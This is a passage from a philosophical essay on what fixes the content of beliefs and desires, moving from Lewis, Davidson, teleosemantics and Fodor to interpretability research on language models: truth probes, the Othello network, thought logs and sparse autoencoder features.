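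Lewis's compulsive thief might be such a case. Giving him money might stop him from stealing if he wants the goods, but it won't if he wants only to take them. A court that followed Dennett could accept that both patterns are real and ask which better predicts his response to money or to therapy. That is a good way to choose a remedy when the predictions differ, but it can't help when they agree, as they do about the woman and her lift.

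*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses a more general worry, raised by Robert Williams. If what the woman believes depends on an interpreter's projects and beliefs, then what the interpreter believes depends on someone else's, and the account becomes circular. Williams therefore prefers to read Dennett as describing how people attribute attitudes, not what attitudes are. The paper disagrees with this reading, but argues that if a human's interests differ from a lion's, the right interpretation of the lion should reflect the lion's interests. This matters a great deal when an interpretation affects how we treat someone. For example, a driver in a hurry shouldn't be able to make it true that the woman wants to get wet.

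In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan gives an interpreter's purposes a more limited role. She distinguishes two kinds of content in scientific theories of the mind. One is mathematical, such as the numbers that a part of the visual system receives and the function it computes from them. The other is everyday content, about things such as edges or flies. She calls this an "intentional gloss", which theorists add to show how the mathematics explains an ability such as seeing.

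Egan imagines a mechanism that helps creatures on Earth to see by detecting the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism helps creatures to see by detecting shadows. A textbook for both planets says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows, but readers complain that the book is hard to use. The publisher goes back to a separate gloss for each planet, and the computational theory stays the same.

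The same applies to a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Its visual states might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things, and Egan thinks there is little point in looking for the one correct answer. Suppose a keeper feeds the frog moving pellets and wonders whether this deceives it. Its states are mistaken if they represent flies, but not if they represent food. The keeper would do better to find out whether pellets are good for frogs, since on Egan's view either interpretation may suit a particular explanation, and so neither gives him a reason to stop using them.

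This view is attractive for the frog, partly because little seems to depend on which gloss we choose, but it is harder to extend to the woman. Egan applies her account only to sciences that try to explain how creatures can represent things at all, not to fields that take representation for granted, as everyday talk about wants does. If all content were a gloss, the purposes of the people who choose the glosses would also need a gloss, which would bring back the circle that worries Williams.

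Realists think there is a fact about what the woman wants even if no observer could discover it. They can point out that limits on evidence often come from the limits of observers. For example, people's inability to see ultraviolet light is no reason to deny that a creature with eyes like a bee's has beliefs about ultraviolet colours. McGinn also appeals to the first-person perspective, much as Blackburn, Searle and Glock appealed to people's authority about their own minds.

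Quine has an answer to this. As George explains, Quine thought that in anyone's own language it is trivially true that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, just as "London" refers to London. The woman's confidence about what she means by "dry" might therefore come from using the word rather than from access to a fact that others lack. But this explains her confidence about her words better than her confidence about which of two opposite things she wants.

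On the realist view, the driver has to decide under uncertainty. He can consider how likely each interpretation is and how bad it would be to act on the wrong one. But both interpretations fit everything he could observe, so any reason to think one more likely must come from a principle about which interpretations to prefer. Without such a principle, he can only compare how bad it would be to leave her in the rain if she wants to stay dry with how bad it would be to give her a lift if she doesn't.

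## What further facts could fix the content of a mental state?

The driver needs a reason to think the woman wants to stay dry, and the obvious one is that most people do. Davidson based a theory of interpretation on such reasons. Other philosophers have looked for a firmer basis in how the world divides into kinds, the creature's history, what causes its thoughts, or what it is like to have them.

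### Charity

When a speaker sincerely says "It's raining", she does so partly because of what her words mean and partly because of what she believes about the weather. An interpreter who knew either could work out the other. At the start he knows neither, so according to Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) he has to settle both together. Under Davidson's principle of charity, he assumes that she is mostly right. If she says the sentence mainly when it rains, it probably means that it's raining, because if it meant that it's dry, she would nearly always be wrong.

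Lewis thought a crude version of this principle would misdescribe Karl if his life had given him misleading evidence, because he should then have some false beliefs. Lewis proposed that Karl's beliefs should be roughly what our own way of learning from evidence would produce in someone with his history. Karl's desires should come from basic values much like ours, allowing for upbringing, since he may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis also required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for moving his body as he does. Four further principles connect these attitudes with language. Lewis preferred to apply them last, because he suspected that Davidson's problem of working out beliefs and meanings from speech was badly indeterminate on its own.

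Charity rules out the interpretation on which the woman wants to get wet and is very bad at achieving it. On another of Armstrong and Mindermann's interpretations, she is perfectly rational and wants to do everything she does, even when she forgets her umbrella. This interpretation would be the best one if the only test were how good a reason it gave her for each action, but charity rules it out because forgetting an umbrella is hardly anyone's basic goal. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, points out that Lewis expected only a modest degree of rationality from people, so an interpreter can explain the forgotten umbrella as a lapse of memory. He also quotes Lewis's example of a desire that charity would never allow, a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

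Davidson thought charity left much less indeterminacy than Quine had found. Hilary Putnam objected, in *Reply to Bernard Williams philosophy as a humanistic discipline*, that charity is only a maxim for translating someone into the interpreter's own language. If no fact makes one translation right, choosing the more charitable one doesn't create such a fact. Lewis could answer that charity is part of the everyday theory that defines belief and desire. On his view, a state that didn't roughly conform to the principle wouldn't be a belief, just as a piece that moved diagonally wouldn't be a rook.

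### Strangers on a train

By 1983, Lewis had concluded that an interpretation could fit the causes and effects of someone's inner states perfectly and still be absurd. Suppose a woman once shared a railway carriage with a stranger she will never see or hear of again. Two possible worlds could match in everything she ever experiences or does, even though the stranger is happy in one and miserable in the other.

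On a sensible interpretation, she might give the happy world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 1, and the miserable world a probability of 0.1 and a value of −1. The expected value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A perverse interpretation swaps the two pairs of numbers, so that she is almost certain the stranger is miserable and is pleased about it. The expected value is still 0.8. No experience could make the two expected values differ, since any evidence that ruled out one of the worlds would also rule out the other.

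Lewis's very simple model left out intentions and changes in people's basic desires, as Elliott notes, though Lewis guessed that a fuller model would have the same problem. The swap also can't make her expect a dry day instead of rain, because she will find out which it is. It affects only her attitudes about parts of the world she will never encounter, which is why Robert Williams calls this the bubble puzzle.

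According to Chalmers in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, the most familiar theories of this kind appeal to means-end rationality, or choosing acts that serve one's goals given one's beliefs. The swap fully preserves this kind of rationality, but we can rule it out because the woman has no evidence that the stranger is miserable and no reason to want him to be. An interpreter therefore needs a view about which beliefs and goals are reasonable, as well as which actions suit them.

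### Adding and quadding

Some perverse interpretations are oddly gerrymandered rather than nasty. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". In one version, something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald the woman has seen is both green and grue. When she says that all emeralds are green, an interpreter could take her to believe that they are all grue, and so that the unobserved ones are blue.

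Lewis's remedy was to prefer contents that involve natural properties. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, as electrons do in their charge. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains that Lewis took the perfectly natural properties from fundamental physics and ranked every other property by the length of its shortest definition in terms of them. "Grue" needs a longer definition than "green", so an interpretation that uses "grue" is worse than one that uses "green", other things being equal.

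Lewis applied this to Kripke's question of why the woman means addition and not quus. He called following a rule like quus "quadding". Quadding is less natural than adding because its rule, unlike the rule for adding, needs an "otherwise" to deal with numbers of 57 or more. So if her states fit both rules equally well, she is adding.

She could still decide to quadd, answering 5 to every large sum, but then something in her thoughts would fit quadding and not adding. Kripke's sceptic demands a fact about her that favours addition. On Lewis's view she doesn't need one, because she counts as adding unless something favours quadding.

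Naturalness also counts against the interpretation on which her word "umbrella" refers to her coat, because the reinterpreted "is wet" takes longer to define than the ordinary one. But naturalness doesn't help with the driver's question, because getting wet is about as natural as staying dry. It doesn't help with the stranger on the train either. Elliott stresses that naturalness was only one of several things that made an interpretation reasonable for Lewis.

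### Why prefer natural properties?

Someone could object that addition only looks simpler because we have a word for it. If a language had one short word for quaddition and another for the function that gives 5 for small numbers and the sum for large ones, its speakers would need an "otherwise" clause to define addition. Lewis's preference is therefore arbitrary unless some properties are more natural than others whatever language people speak.

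Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that everyone has to accept some distinction like this between properties. If green had no advantage over "green if I observe it and purple if I don't", every observed emerald would support the conclusion that unobserved emeralds are purple just as well as the conclusion that they are green. The same argument works for any colour and any subject, so nobody could learn anything about the unobserved from experience.

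This is a strong argument, but it supports a different preference from the one Lewis described. As Weatherson says, colours are easy to generalise about even though they have little importance in physics. Being an electron is important in physics, but someone who didn't know this would have no special reason to generalise about electrons. Weatherson therefore distinguishes naturalness that matters to reasoning from naturalness that matters to physics, and thinks that only the first affects content. The woman has enough evidence to conclude that all emeralds are green but not that they are all grue, so a charitable interpreter would already attribute the belief about green to her.

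Defining naturalness through physics is difficult. Williams doubts anyone knows what a definition of a shoe in terms of particles would look like. We could say instead that some properties are just more natural than others, but it isn't clear how to combine such comparisons across words. Suppose three interpretations, A, B and C, give different meanings to "rock", "tree" and "human". A's meanings could be more natural than B's for two of the words, B's more natural than C's for two, and C's more natural than A's for two. None of the three would be most natural overall.

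Williams also considers measuring length by definitions in English. That would avoid particles, but it is hard to say why English should be privileged. If French speakers used "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green, the theory would tend to assign their word a meaning closer to that of the English "green".

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), a summary of his book, Williams derives the preference for natural properties from the more general claim that the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and does. His account of rationality takes for granted facts about which evidence justifies which beliefs, and which beliefs and desires justify which actions. Good reasoners look for explanations, and strange properties such as grue explain nothing, so interpreting her as thinking in terms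 of them would make her a worse reasoner.

Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, discusses an imaginary case that the philosopher Imogen Dickie raised against this view. A woman called Sally watches red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do so. In fact a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet as it pleases, and their colour has nothing to do with it. Redness explains no more here than a gerrymandered alternative would, yet Sally still seems to be thinking about red. Williams replies that her conclusion, though false, is justified because it is a good explanation of what she has seen. He concedes that this requires redness to count as the right sort of property even in a world where it explains nothing. This seems right about Sally, but it means that facts about good reasoning, rather than facts about what explains what around her, fix what she is thinking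 about.

### Flies, food and small dark things

Williams thinks that perceptual states get their content from their functions rather than from rationality, much as a thermostat's metal strip represents the temperature of a room because its function is to bend in response to it. Teleosemantics is the view that the content of mental representations in general depends on functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of this view usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, which have the function of secreting saliva because that effect explains why animals still have them.

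One proposal adds a creature's history to the evidence and uses it to determine the functions of the creature's internal states. This allows for mistakes, because something can fail to perform its function. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping. Likewise, a state can represent food when there isn't any, if its function is to occur when food is present.

The standard test case is a frog whose keeper fed it pellets. It snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including lead pellets. Which of these snaps are mistakes depends on what the frog's inner state represents.

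| What the frog snaps at | If the state represents a fly | If it represents food | If it represents a small, dark, moving thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A food pellet | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the frog's state, namely those that control the tongue and digest the catch. These systems helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so she says the state represents food. On her view, the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a lead pellet but not when it snaps at a food pellet.

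Karen Neander derives the content from the system that produces the state. Natural selection favoured visual cells that responded to small, dark, moving things, because doing so got frogs fed. Cells that respond to a lead pellet are doing what they evolved to do. So on her account the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, and it is correct even when the frog swallows lead. It could still be mistaken if damaged cells fired when nothing was there.

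Nicholas Shea fixes a state's content by asking which correlation best explains how the system came to succeed at its task. The frog's state correlates with both small dark things and food, but the correlation with small dark things helped frogs only because such things were usually food. His approach therefore favours food, or something close to it, as Millikan's does. Unlike Millikan, he requires the state to carry information about what it represents, and he allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution.

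The three accounts give little support to "fly" as the content, since any edible insect would have kept the frog's ancestors alive. It is harder to choose between "food" and "small dark thing". Neander's answer, "small dark thing", matches how a biologist would explain what the frog can and can't tell apart. Millikan's answer, "food", explains why snapping is worth the effort. But snapping helped the ancestors only when the insect wasn't poisonous and no snake was waiting, so Millikan needs a reason to leave these conditions out of the content.

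More facts about evolution would not obviously help, because all three philosophers could agree on the frog's entire history and still disagree about which part of it determines content. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy in functions as the main objection to teleological theories.

History alone also doesn't settle whether a state is about rabbits or rabbit parts. In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan objected that any natural relation between a mental state and cows also holds between the state and undetached parts of cows. Dan Ryder replied that evolution selected the visual system for tracking whole objects, because the most natural explanation of its success mentions objects and not their undetached parts. He compared this with physics, where we say that protons attract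 electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. The reply is plausible, but it depends on some explanations being more natural than others, which is very close to Lewis's preference.

### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's molecules turn into an exact physical copy of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman seems to recognise Davidson's friends and writes what look like philosophy articles. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone, or mean what Davidson meant by "house", because it had never learned the word.

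Swampman matches Davidson in behaviour and mechanism, so if the two differ in what they think, the difference must lie in their pasts. The case is a bigger problem for teleosemantics than for Davidson's own view, because Swampman has no ancestors and natural selection did not produce any of his parts. If all content depends on functions that come from selection, he has no thoughts about anything, not even the belief that he has two hands.

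Many people find this hard to believe. Williams discusses a similar case, in which a duplicate of Sally forms by chance in a world without other living things. He is tempted to say that the duplicate's experience represents the red tomato in front of her, and resists "only with effort". But he finds it just as hard to resist thinking that her experience is *supposed* to occur when something red is there. He thinks this second thought is a mistake, because the duplicate has no history to give her experience a purpose, and on his theory the first thought is the same mistake.

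That reply shows the theory is consistent, but someone who is sure that the duplicate sees a tomato could just as well conclude that perception doesn't depend on history. Shea's view is easier to accept, because Swampman could gain functions as he learned from his surroundings. He would begin without thoughts and acquire them gradually, although nobody who met him would notice any change. The case is too far-fetched for our reactions to it to refute a theory of how actual animals think, but it shows how much such theories depend on history.

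### Which cause?

Another approach is to fix a state's content by what reliably causes it now. The height of the alcohol in a thermometer carries information about the temperature because it depends on the temperature. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, describes why content can't simply be information. If a thermometer has a small hole in it, the alcohol may stand at the 10-degree mark when the temperature is 12. Strictly, then, the height carries only the information that the glass is intact and it is 10 degrees, or that the glass has a hole and it is warmer, and so on for every other possible fault. If thoughts worked like this, whatever caused a thought would be part of what it was about, and no thought could be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

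Fred Dretske suggested counting only the information that a state carries under suitable conditions. But Ryder points out that recognising a tuba takes good light and recognising a star takes darkness, so we seem to have to know what a thought is about before we can say which conditions suit it.

Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. Suppose that rain causes the woman to think "rain", and that a neighbour's sprinkler spraying her window sometimes does too. If rain didn't cause this thought, the sprinkler wouldn't either, since it causes the thought only by looking like rain. But if the sprinkler stopped causing the thought, perhaps because she found out about the sprinkler, rain would still cause it. The link with the sprinkler depends on the link with rain and not the other way round, so the thought is about rain, and she is mistaken when the sprinkler causes it. Fodor's test doesn't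 depend on history, so Swampman could have thoughts under it as soon as he came into existence.

Rain affects her only through a chain of other causes, including drops on the window, light, and activity in her eyes. Every link is present whenever she sees rain, so why is her thought about the rain and not about the activity in her eyes? By Fodor's test, it might even seem to be about that activity, since rain can make her think of rain by sight only by affecting her eyes. Fodor's answer, as Ryder explains it, is that she could also come to think of rain through its sound, a damp sleeve, or a remark in any language she understands. The list of sensory patterns that could lead to the thought is endless. Fodor held that rain can figure in a law of nature but an open-ended list can't, so the thought is about rain.

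Fodor's test works well for people, but not where perception is fixed and simple. Only a limited range of patterns in a frog's eye makes it snap, so the test gives no clear reason to say that the frog's state represents anything beyond its own eye. Ryder suggests that a defender of the test could accept this result.

Asymmetric dependence also fails to rule out Egan's rival contents. Whenever rabbits cause a thought, so do undetached rabbit parts, and it is hard to see how one causal link could survive without the other. Fodor requires that the cause be covered by a law, which might exclude the parts, but only if laws concern rabbits and not their undetached parts. That assumption again treats some ways of dividing up the world as better than others.

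### What it is like to think

Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham rejected these theories and defended phenomenal intentionality, the view that the most basic kind of content comes from conscious experience. On this view, what it is like to think that a rabbit has a tail differs from what it is like to think that some undetached rabbit parts have one, even if the same words run through one's mind. People plainly know which of these they are thinking. They argued that if no facts about behaviour, causes or functions account for this, experience must do so.

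If they are right, the woman's experience makes it true that she is thinking of rabbits and wants to stay dry. Her experience would then be the hidden fact realists were hoping for, and she has access to it even though the driver doesn't. Swampman would presumably have it too, if an exact physical copy has the same experiences.

Part of the argument relies on the failure of other theories. Adam Pautz, who also believes that experience has content of its own, said in the same blog discussion that this sort of argument isn't especially strong by itself. Philosophers may not have found the right theory yet.

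Others deny that thinking has any special feel beyond the words, images and emotions that go with it. When the woman thinks about rain, she may hear the word "rain" in her head and picture a wet street. But an interpreter can ask what the word and the picture stand for, just as he could if she had spoken or drawn them. Kripke similarly argued that even if meaning addition by "plus" came with its own feeling, like a headache, no one could work out from the feeling what to answer when asked for 68 + 57.

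Horgan and his colleagues can reply that an experience of thinking has its content by nature, so it doesn't need interpreting as a sign does. This would stop the regress, but it doesn't explain how a brief experience settles the answers to infinitely many sums. It also leaves the content of most of the woman's beliefs unexplained. She believes that 53 is less than 57 even while she is asleep and has no experience of thinking it. Defenders usually say that such beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they would produce, which brings dispositions back into the account.

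Williams also doubts that experience is enough for belief. He imagines a creature that has all of Sally's conscious experiences but whose responses come from an enormous table, like those of Block's machine. He thinks it would lack her rich beliefs despite sharing her experiences. Someone who thinks experience fixes content could reply that the table would prevent the creature's thoughts from leading to one another as Sally's do. That may be right, but then content depends on the connections between thoughts as well as on what it is like to have them.

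### Facts and rules

Each proposal adds a fact about the world that the rival interpretations left out, a rule for choosing between them, or both.

| Proposal | What it finds in the world | What rule it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nothing beyond the facts about the person that all sides accept | Prefer reasonable beliefs and desires |
| Naturalness | How far things really resemble one another | Prefer contents that involve such resemblances |
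| History | Which past effects explain why a mechanism exists | Look to the system that produces a state, or to those that use it |
| Asymmetric dependence | Which causal links would survive without which others | Choose the link on which the others depend, and ignore nearer ones |
| Conscious experience | What it is like to think something | None, if experience has its content by nature |

Conscious experience is the only proposal that offers a fact and needs no rule, but that fact is also the most in doubt. Scientists can investigate facts about evolution and causal dependence, but these leave open whether a state is about food or small dark things, or about rain or the activity in someone's eyes. Williams would count charity's rule as a fact too, since he thinks there are facts about what is reasonable. He admits that we know these facts mainly for human beings, and that interpreting an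 alien would require an account of alien rationality that nobody has.

Lewis held that the rules are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. If so, the driver isn't guessing when he applies them, because given everything else about the woman, it is true by definition that she wants to stay dry, just as someone with no spouse is by definition unmarried. But Elliott's account of Lewis makes the driver's conclusion look less like a discovery about her. Like Davidson, Lewis compared contents to the numbers on a temperature scale, which we assign to keep track of states and their effects. Elliott compares the extra principles to the choice of a zero and a unit for the scale. If charity is a choice like that, a rival who rejects it makes no mistake about the woman, and the driver needs some other reason to care which principles he uses.

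## Do the internal states of language models show what they believe and which concepts they use?

Nobody could know every physical fact about Karl, so Lewis didn't regard working out Karl's mind from those facts as a real-life task. Engineers come much closer to that knowledge with a language model. They can record every number inside it, change any of them, and run the same input again to see what happens.

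A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists, passing information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model uses the final list to give every possible next token a probability. Researchers can read all the numbers in these lists, called activations, but none has a label such as "rain" or "belief".

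### Probes and thought logs

Researchers often try to supply the labels with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. To test whether a model keeps track of singular and plural subjects, for example, they can record its activations at one layer for many sentences, then train a probe to identify the sentences with plural subjects from those activations alone. Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and classify the subject as plural if the total is above a threshold. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

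The model might still make no use of this information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a test. A model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". If researchers erase the information about number from its activations and the model then gets the verb wrong, it was using that information. But this shows only that the state has a causal role, and a representation must also be able to be mistaken. To say when the state is mistaken, we need a theory of what it is supposed to indicate, such as the theory that training selected it for tracking number. The frog raised the same problem, with evolution in place of training.

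With such a theory, researchers can investigate errors. If the model writes "are" after a singular subject and the probe reads "plural", they can shift the activations towards "singular". If the verb then changes to "is", the change is evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that researchers try to work out a model's propositional attitudes from its internal mechanisms. A list of active concepts would not be enough to identify the proposition, because a model in which the concepts of killing and humans are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers would also need to identify the attitude, since believing that a war has started is different from wanting one.

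Chalmers aims to produce a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The log might have to include only active judgements, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, along with endlessly many other such consequences. Chalmers avoids the question of whether the system has a mind by using a broader notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat has a goal.

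He thinks probes fall well short of a thought log. Researchers usually need a separate probe for each proposition, so they won't find thoughts that nobody anticipated. They also need to know the right answers to train a probe, and it is unclear how they could train one to find a system's goals without already knowing those goals. In 2024, Feng and colleagues partly addressed the need for separate probes. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country, which let them decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

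### Four conditions for belief

Before anyone can log a model's beliefs, they need to know what would count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state is mostly true, on subjects where they would expect the model to know the truth.
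2. Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences using "and", "or" and "not".
3. Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

The accuracy condition resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Lewis would have asked whether the beliefs were reasonable given the evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein chose truth because it is much easier to test. It is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet.

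In their example of use, a user who is about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the activations for the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push them towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, that suggests it was using the activations as a belief. If it instead recommends the apple or writes nonsense, the researchers might have damaged the model.

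Uniformity has a different purpose from the other conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal, with one method for geography and another for arithmetic. They include uniformity because researchers want to decode beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. A model that fails this condition may therefore still have beliefs, but they would be hard to decode.

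Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to examine a model's internal states, partly because its behaviour gave them little evidence of what it believes. Economists can find out what people expect by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also said that models did no long-term planning. That was a better reason in 2024 than it is now, when many models work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks.

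### Looking for truth

The earliest truth probes illustrate why accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time, but the sentences were all affirmative, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein summarise work in which they added negated sentences. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

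In 2022, Burns and colleagues had instead looked for a pattern in the activations that treated sentences consistently, without using labels for which sentences were true. This method also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein reworded sentences using negations. Many properties besides truth are consistent in the required way, including being believed by most Westerners, so the probe may pick up one of those instead.

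Marks and Tegmark reported better results in 2023. Using simple linear probes, they found truth directions in larger models. If each list of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, true sentences lie further one way along a truth direction and false sentences lie further the other way. They also asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and moved its activations along the direction. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this could change whether the model treated a statement as true. However, the direction for positive statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negative ones.

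Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions instead of one. One is a general truth direction, and the other is sensitive to polarity, meaning its relation to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". In a simplified version, each sentence produces two numbers.

| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
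| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training a probe on only the first two sentences doesn't favour either number. If the probe adds the two numbers, it will classify every positive sentence correctly but perform at chance on the negated ones. This would explain much of the early failure, but not why training on some negated sentences didn't help, since those sentences should have favoured the correct number.

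Friedman and Duede worry that a truth direction that a model never uses, or uses only in a few cases, would be very unlike anything in human thought. But the polarity-sensitive number in the table only shows whether the sentence would be true without "not". Someone deciding whether Paris is not in Spain might well first ask whether it is in Spain. A model may likewise evaluate the parts of a sentence before the whole, which is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes work better at later layers for more complex sentences.

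In May 2026, Friedman and Duede concluded that there was still no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. They cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues as further evidence that researchers can overcome many of the early problems, but note that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for use unclear. Results from the models of 2023 and 2024 may not hold for much more capable ones.

Even a probe that never made a mistake might be tracking something other than truth, such as expert opinion. To train and test it, researchers need sentences whose truth is settled, and the true ones are also those that scientists accept and that are easy to verify online. Researchers can separate truth from popular opinion by including common misconceptions. Separating it from expert opinion is much harder, because they rely on experts to label the sentences. They would need claims that the experts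 have got wrong and the model has got right, and they could recognise these only after the experts had changed their minds.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and each player flips any of the opponent's discs trapped between their own. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. They never gave it the state of the board, yet they could use probes on its activations to identify which squares held black discs and which held white. Chalmers describes an intervention in which researchers changed the activations for a black disc on a square to those for a white one. The network then predicted moves that fit a board with a white disc there.

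Li and colleagues' probes were non-linear, so they could combine activations in complicated ways. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Here, "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

To see why the labels matter, suppose one number in the activations encodes whose disc is on a square and another encodes whose turn it is.

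| Whose turn | Disc on the square | Number for the disc (+1 if mine) | Number for the turn (+1 if Black's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black's | White | −1 | +1 |
| White's | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White's | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe can read "mine" directly from the number for the disc, but it can't read "black", because the disc is black when the two numbers are the same and white when they differ. Whatever weights the probe gives the two numbers, black and white discs have the same average total, so no threshold separates them. A non-linear probe can read "black" by multiplying the numbers.

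The activations carry the same information whether we describe the board as "mine" and "yours" or as "black" and "white", since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. The simpler probe therefore doesn't show that the network has the concept *mine* and not the concept *black*, but it does give us a clue about the mechanism. The rules of Othello are the same for both players if we state them in terms of "mine" and "yours", so a network that stores the board this way can use one procedure for every move.

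An intervention would be a better test of this than simplicity. Researchers could change only the activations that indicate whose turn it is. If later layers use colours, they also need the turn to compute the legal moves, so the network should start predicting the other player's moves. If they use "mine" and "yours", its predictions should stay the same. This would give evidence about which distinction the network uses, even though its activations contain both.

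The word "mine" would still be misleading, because the network predicts moves for both players and has no side of its own. "Belonging to the player about to move" is better, but "the same colour as the next disc" fits equally well. It is also unclear whether the network represents discs at all. If people played the same game with pencil marks on paper, they would produce the same lists of moves, and a network trained on them would be no different.

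Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a more general version of this problem. Researchers have found that words for similar colours produce similar activations, so the pattern of activations partly mirrors the relations between the colours. Williams points out that such correspondences are easy to find. Some may be coincidences, and others may arise because the activations mirror something else, such as how people use colour words, which in turn mirrors the colours. He argues that a correspondence can help give a state its content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

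The Othello network does well by this standard, since changing its activations for a square changes its moves appropriately. But it seems to use the pattern of positions in the game, which is the same whether the game is played with discs or pencil marks.

### Concepts without human words

Researchers who train a probe begin with a human label, so if the network has a concept that no human shares, they can find at best a near match. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system could have such concepts. They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger for no obvious reason. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and other sources, identifies a crucial factor, and gives a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent period of high pressure as examples. The factor might be an unknown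 disease, or it might cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have, in which case we couldn't say what sort of thing it was.

Quine's linguist assumed she could translate "gavagai" into some phrase of English, however strange. Cappelen and Dever think such translation might fail for an AI system, because none of our categories would sort things as the system does. A system that produces English sentences could still be using our words to express its own contents.

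Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to cope with the possibility that a system has concepts unlike ours. We could look for a human concept that is similar to the system's or overlaps with it, or we could learn the system's concept, perhaps by introducing a word such as "gloobish" for whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes. They call their discussion exploratory, and they argue that alien concepts are possible, not that anyone has found one. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they add that tests designed for human minds would be a poor measure of minds with contents unlike ours.

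Some findings could bear on this possibility. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained sparse auto-encoders without starting from human labels. These are networks that re-describe a model's activations using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to Chalmers, the largest one had 34 million features, and just under half of them seemed to be interpretable by humans. One feature was active when text or pictures concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

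The features without an interpretation might be alien concepts or by-products of the method. Researchers could support the first reading by checking whether such a feature predicts and controls the model's behaviour on new inputs better than any human label does. Even labelled features may not match their labels exactly. Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and treats this as a sign that such representations are fragile. The feature might instead stand for something slightly broader than the Golden Gate Bridge, for which English has no word.

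### Many explanations of one network

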